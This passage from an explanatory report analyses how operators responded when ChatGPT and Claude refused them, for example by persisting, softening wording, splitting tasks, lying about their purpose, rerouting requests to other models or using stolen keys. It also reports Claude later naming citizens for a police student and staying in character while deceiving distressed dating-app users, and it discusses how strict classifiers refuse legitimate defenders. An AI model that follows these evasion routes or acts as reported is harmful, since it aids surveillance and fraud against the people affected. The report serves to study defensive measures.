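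The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

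Neither ruling settles how far the government may go in using AI to analyse information about Americans. Even if Anthropic wins, the department can buy from a company that sets no such limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns.

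## What operators did when the chatbot refused

When a chatbot refuses people in the middle of a job, they can often look for another supplier, as the Defense Department could when Anthropic turned down its terms. They can also ask again or change the job a little. OpenAI and Anthropic have described cases of all three.

| Operation | What the chatbot refused | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi | Help with planning it | The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT |
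| Russian-directed radio operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | The operator turned to anonymous sources |
| Election platform for Malaysia | Parts of the dossiers and some of the language | The operators accepted milder wording and kept building |
| Chinese police academy student | A weekly "stability maintenance" report | Claude later wrote guidance naming 10 citizens |
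| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Covert interrogation and fake personas in bulk | Claude still helped with messages and translation |
| Two Iranian security units | Explicit profiling and propaganda | Claude still wrote much of their surveillance software |
| Iranian hacker targeting people in Iran | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Claude helped with smaller pieces of the work |

The two companies chose which episodes to publish. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would leave them little to report, so the table probably makes refusals look less effective than they are.

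### The plan that ChatGPT declined

In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement gave ChatGPT a six-part plan to discredit Takaichi, according to OpenAI. The plan included general hostile comments and separate attacks over immigration, the cost of living and alleged far-right sympathies. It also included stirring up anger at American tariffs and spreading favourable accounts of life in Inner Mongolia.

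ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending prompts for a while. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign. The report included five of the plan's six parts, omitting only the one on Inner Mongolia.

The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all. The operators also seem to have had other AI tools. An account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art, used the campaign's hashtag and posted five cartoons, four of which it listed as AI-generated. OpenAI does not think its models made them. The campaign found almost no audience, but most of its accounts were new and platforms quickly removed many of them, which would have hurt even a better-planned campaign.

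OpenAI benefited from the user's return because the status report contained the hashtag that let its investigators trace the campaign. They would not have seen it if the company had closed the account in mid-October. But leaving such an account open is risky, because the user can get help with other work in the meantime. This user had ChatGPT edit reports on the harassment of dissidents.

### Milder words for the same job

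The operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Anthropic says the operator switched to anonymous sources after Claude refused, but does not say whether listeners could still tell whom the stories were about. If they couldn't, the refusal may have prevented arrests or worse. When Claude pointed out that the operator's system for scoring employees gave weight to their politics, the operator reworded the criteria in neutral terms and kept them.

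In the Malaysian case, Claude recognised one of the fabricated dossiers as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operators negotiated milder wording and went on building the same platform. Claude's objections probably achieved little, because milder wording does not make a false accusation true or change how software for running a thousand fake accounts works. Objecting to wording does more good when the words themselves would cause the harm, such as a name read out on the radio.

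### When persistence worked

Some operators got past a refusal. Claude declined to produce the police academy student's weekly report, but after further prompting it wrote the guidance naming 10 citizens. In another of the three linked Chinese operations, Claude complied through many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". The case with no refusals is more worrying for an investigator, because even a failed refusal leaves a record that something was wrong.

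Anthropic gives a refusal rate for only one of the operations in the table. In that operation, an Iranian was building spying tools and fake login pages to use against people in Iran, and Claude refused nine of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks.

An operator who makes many requests can still get answers from a chatbot that refuses nine out of ten. For illustration, if each request had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that the first ten would all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The operator would therefore have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

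The same operator would get nine refusals, on average, before the first success. Nine refusals on one account should attract attention, but the Iranian operator used free accounts registered as 16 separate one-person organisations. If the refusals were spread evenly, there would be about one for every two organisations, and a provider would have to connect the accounts to see a pattern.

### Requests that give nothing away

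Better training could make chatbots refuse more openly malicious requests, but some harmful requests look harmless. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps that the company advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

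Lack of information doesn't excuse every failure in that case. Some users told the characters that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

The chatbot refused the two Iranian security units far more often when they asked outright for profiling or propaganda than when they asked for software. The purpose is fairly plain when someone requests a file on a named person's beliefs, but usually not when they request code for a website or database.

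Requests for hacking help are especially hard to judge because defenders have to do much of what attackers do. A security tester checking whether a flaw is dangerous may need the same code as a criminal, and the model receives only the code and a claim about its purpose. GTG-1002's operators lied about their purpose and split the attack into parts that looked like routine work. Stolen API keys make judging harder still, because the account belongs to a real customer with a legitimate business.

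A stricter model would catch more of these requests, but only by refusing more people who had good reasons to ask.

### Taking the work to another model

The most organised response to refusals in Anthropic's report came from the developers of a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. They added a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them, so the scientists may not have noticed that Claude had limits.

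Criminals on underground forums describe a similar choice. ReliaQuest (2026), a security company, found them complaining that the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT made attacks unreliable. One forum member called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". According to ReliaQuest, criminals now prefer open-weight models without restrictions, such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. These are less capable than the best commercial models, but they behave more predictably and run privately on the user's computer, where no provider can end a session.

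Forum posts are a weak guide to what criminals use. Transmit Security, another security vendor, expects them to combine commercial and open models instead of switching entirely to open ones. It cites Google's finding that some "private" criminal models sold underground were repackaged commercial services and open-source software. Google concluded that criminals often struggle to build capable models and depend on hosted ones. The theft of API keys supports this view, since criminals wouldn't need to steal access to Claude if a free model did everything as well.

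Unrestricted models are easy to find. In July 2026 the security vendor ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models with labels such as "uncensored" on the sharing site Hugging Face. They had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days, though one user or program can download the same model many times. Most of the users were probably not criminals, because unrestricted models also appeal to novelists, researchers and anyone who dislikes refusals.

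The main drawback of open models is that they are worse at hacking than the leading American models, but Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that the gap is narrowing.

### Moonshot removes some of the knowledge

Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer can't reverse the release of such a model.

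Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to reduce the danger earlier by removing material on cyberattacks from its model's training data, so that the model would know less about them. The company introduced the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). (Parameters are a model's numerical settings.)

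Moonshot's effort to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

With the removal, the share of the test that the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, a real reduction in its score. But the new model still beat its predecessor by 48 points. Without the removal, it would have led by 57.5, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

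One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming and reasoning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and a model that writes and corrects software well can work out much of what Moonshot deleted. Anthropic's research on distillation (training one model on another's answers) supports this explanation, because it found that a model trained this way could gain dangerous hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about hacking. Anthropic is not neutral, since it accuses Moonshot of training on Claude's answers without permission, but its finding is consistent with Moonshot's own numbers.

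British and American agencies had tested the earlier Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed. Its limited ability was more of an obstacle than its safeguards. The agencies gave it 41 tasks based on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and K3 never got that part to run code of its choice. The most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 of the tasks on average, though the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

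K3.1 Pro is much more capable than its predecessor even after the removal, and AsiaOne reports that Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Anyone can strip refusals out of a model once its weights are public, so removing knowledge is better than relying on refusals. In this case, though, the model's general progress added far more ability than the removal took away.

### What refusals and the other safeguards achieved

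Some refused requests seem to have gone no further. Anthropic does not report that the operator in Syria found another way to get help with covert interrogation or to produce fake personas in bulk. The operator could have used another model without Anthropic knowing, but even then the refusal would have delayed the operator a little and probably meant using a tool the operator liked less.

A block can also alert investigators. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers stopped a request for help with a grant application for research that might have made a virus more dangerous. Although the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, Anthropic's staff investigated further because the research was linked to a military institute, and they found the covert platform for life scientists.

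Classifiers can also limit the quality of the help. Over several weeks, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. Its restrictions on biology are unusually strict, so a hacker might not be limited to weaker models.

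Checks on users' identity and location were less effective. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian propagandists opened accounts using VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were, so their conversations identified them better than their registration details did.

Bans often stopped operators only briefly. The operator of the scientists' platform was back within days, and the person behind the fake news operation in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts. Bans are more effective when companies tell each other about them. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service, and Anthropic used the tip to find an operation mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

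### Why was there no hacking on the strongest models?

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, the period its September report covers, and points to the extra safeguards on these models. Mishcon de Reya says that when Fable detects a cybersecurity request, it passes the request to a less capable model. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic's most capable models now block prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, as each request comes in.

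There is some evidence that attackers wanted these models and that the safeguards deterred them. The group that attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude. ReliaQuest quotes a criminal discussing GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, who said that even the smartest model would be "useless for our purposes" without a way past its restrictions.

But attackers also had less opportunity to misuse the strongest models. Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the general public. Criminals were discussing Fable 5 as one of the newest models in June 2026, so it was probably available for only part of the nine months. At least one group did misuse a model of this class to copy its abilities, so lack of access can't be the whole explanation.

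Many attackers may not have needed a stronger model. Lawfare, a national security website, describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 vague instructions that required little skill and left the details to the model. Lawfare argues that the same person could now do this with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on the user's own computer, because ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models. Price may also have mattered, but not to attackers who used stolen keys, because someone else paid for their use.

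Anthropic may also have missed some misuse. This seems less likely on Fable than on its other models, because the company keeps Fable prompts for 30 days specifically to look for misuse.

The safeguards are probably part of the reason there has been no known case, but a few months without one is weak evidence of how much they helped. A count of the hacking requests that Fable blocked would be better evidence. If many attackers tried and failed, the safeguards worked, but if hardly anyone tried, the other explanations become more plausible. The attackers still did serious damage with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, so keeping them off the strongest models limited their abilities but did not stop them.

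### Defenders who get refused

A hospital's security staff may need to take apart malware they find, or test whether criminals could exploit a newly published flaw in the hospital's systems. A classifier strict enough to stop most attackers will sometimes stop the staff too, possibly while the hospital is under attack.

Anthropic's solution is to check who is asking. According to Guru and colleagues, it routes the riskier tasks that attackers and defenders share through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders continue. In biology, too, the company found that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and it now considers limiting access to trusted users the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities.

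Guru and colleagues give no figures on how many defenders Anthropic refuses or how long approval takes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this hinders them. People without a large employer to vouch for them are probably affected most, such as a volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of companies use. An attacker can also switch to an unrestricted model immediately, while hospital staff may have to use software their employer has approved.

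AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without the safeguards. But this helps only defenders who can use the closed models, so anyone who spends those months waiting for approval gains nothing from it.

Verified access also gives criminals a new kind of login to steal. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. Someone who stole an approved defender's login would get a model that refuses less and a convincing reason for asking it to attack something. The provider therefore still has to monitor approved customers, which is hard because a security company's ordinary work looks more like an attack than almost any other customer's.
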